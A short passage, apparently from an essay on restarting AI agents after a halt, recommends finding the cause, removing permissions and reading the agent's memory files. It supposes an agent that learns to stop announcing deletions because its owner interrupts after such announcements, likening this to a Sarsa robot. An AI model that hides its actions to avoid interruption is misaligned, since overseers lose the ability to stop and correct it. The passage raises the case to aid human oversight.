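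For an ordinary agent, the conditions for restart could be more modest. Somebody should first find the cause, deal with anything the first run left half done, and remove any permission that contributed to the problem. They should also read what the agent wrote about the halt in its memory files. Yue's agent recorded the rule it had broken. An agent could instead record that its owner tends to interrupt after it announces a deletion, and in later runs it might stop announcing deletions. This would be the same lesson the Sarsa robot learned, but stored in a text file that a person can correct before restarting the agent.
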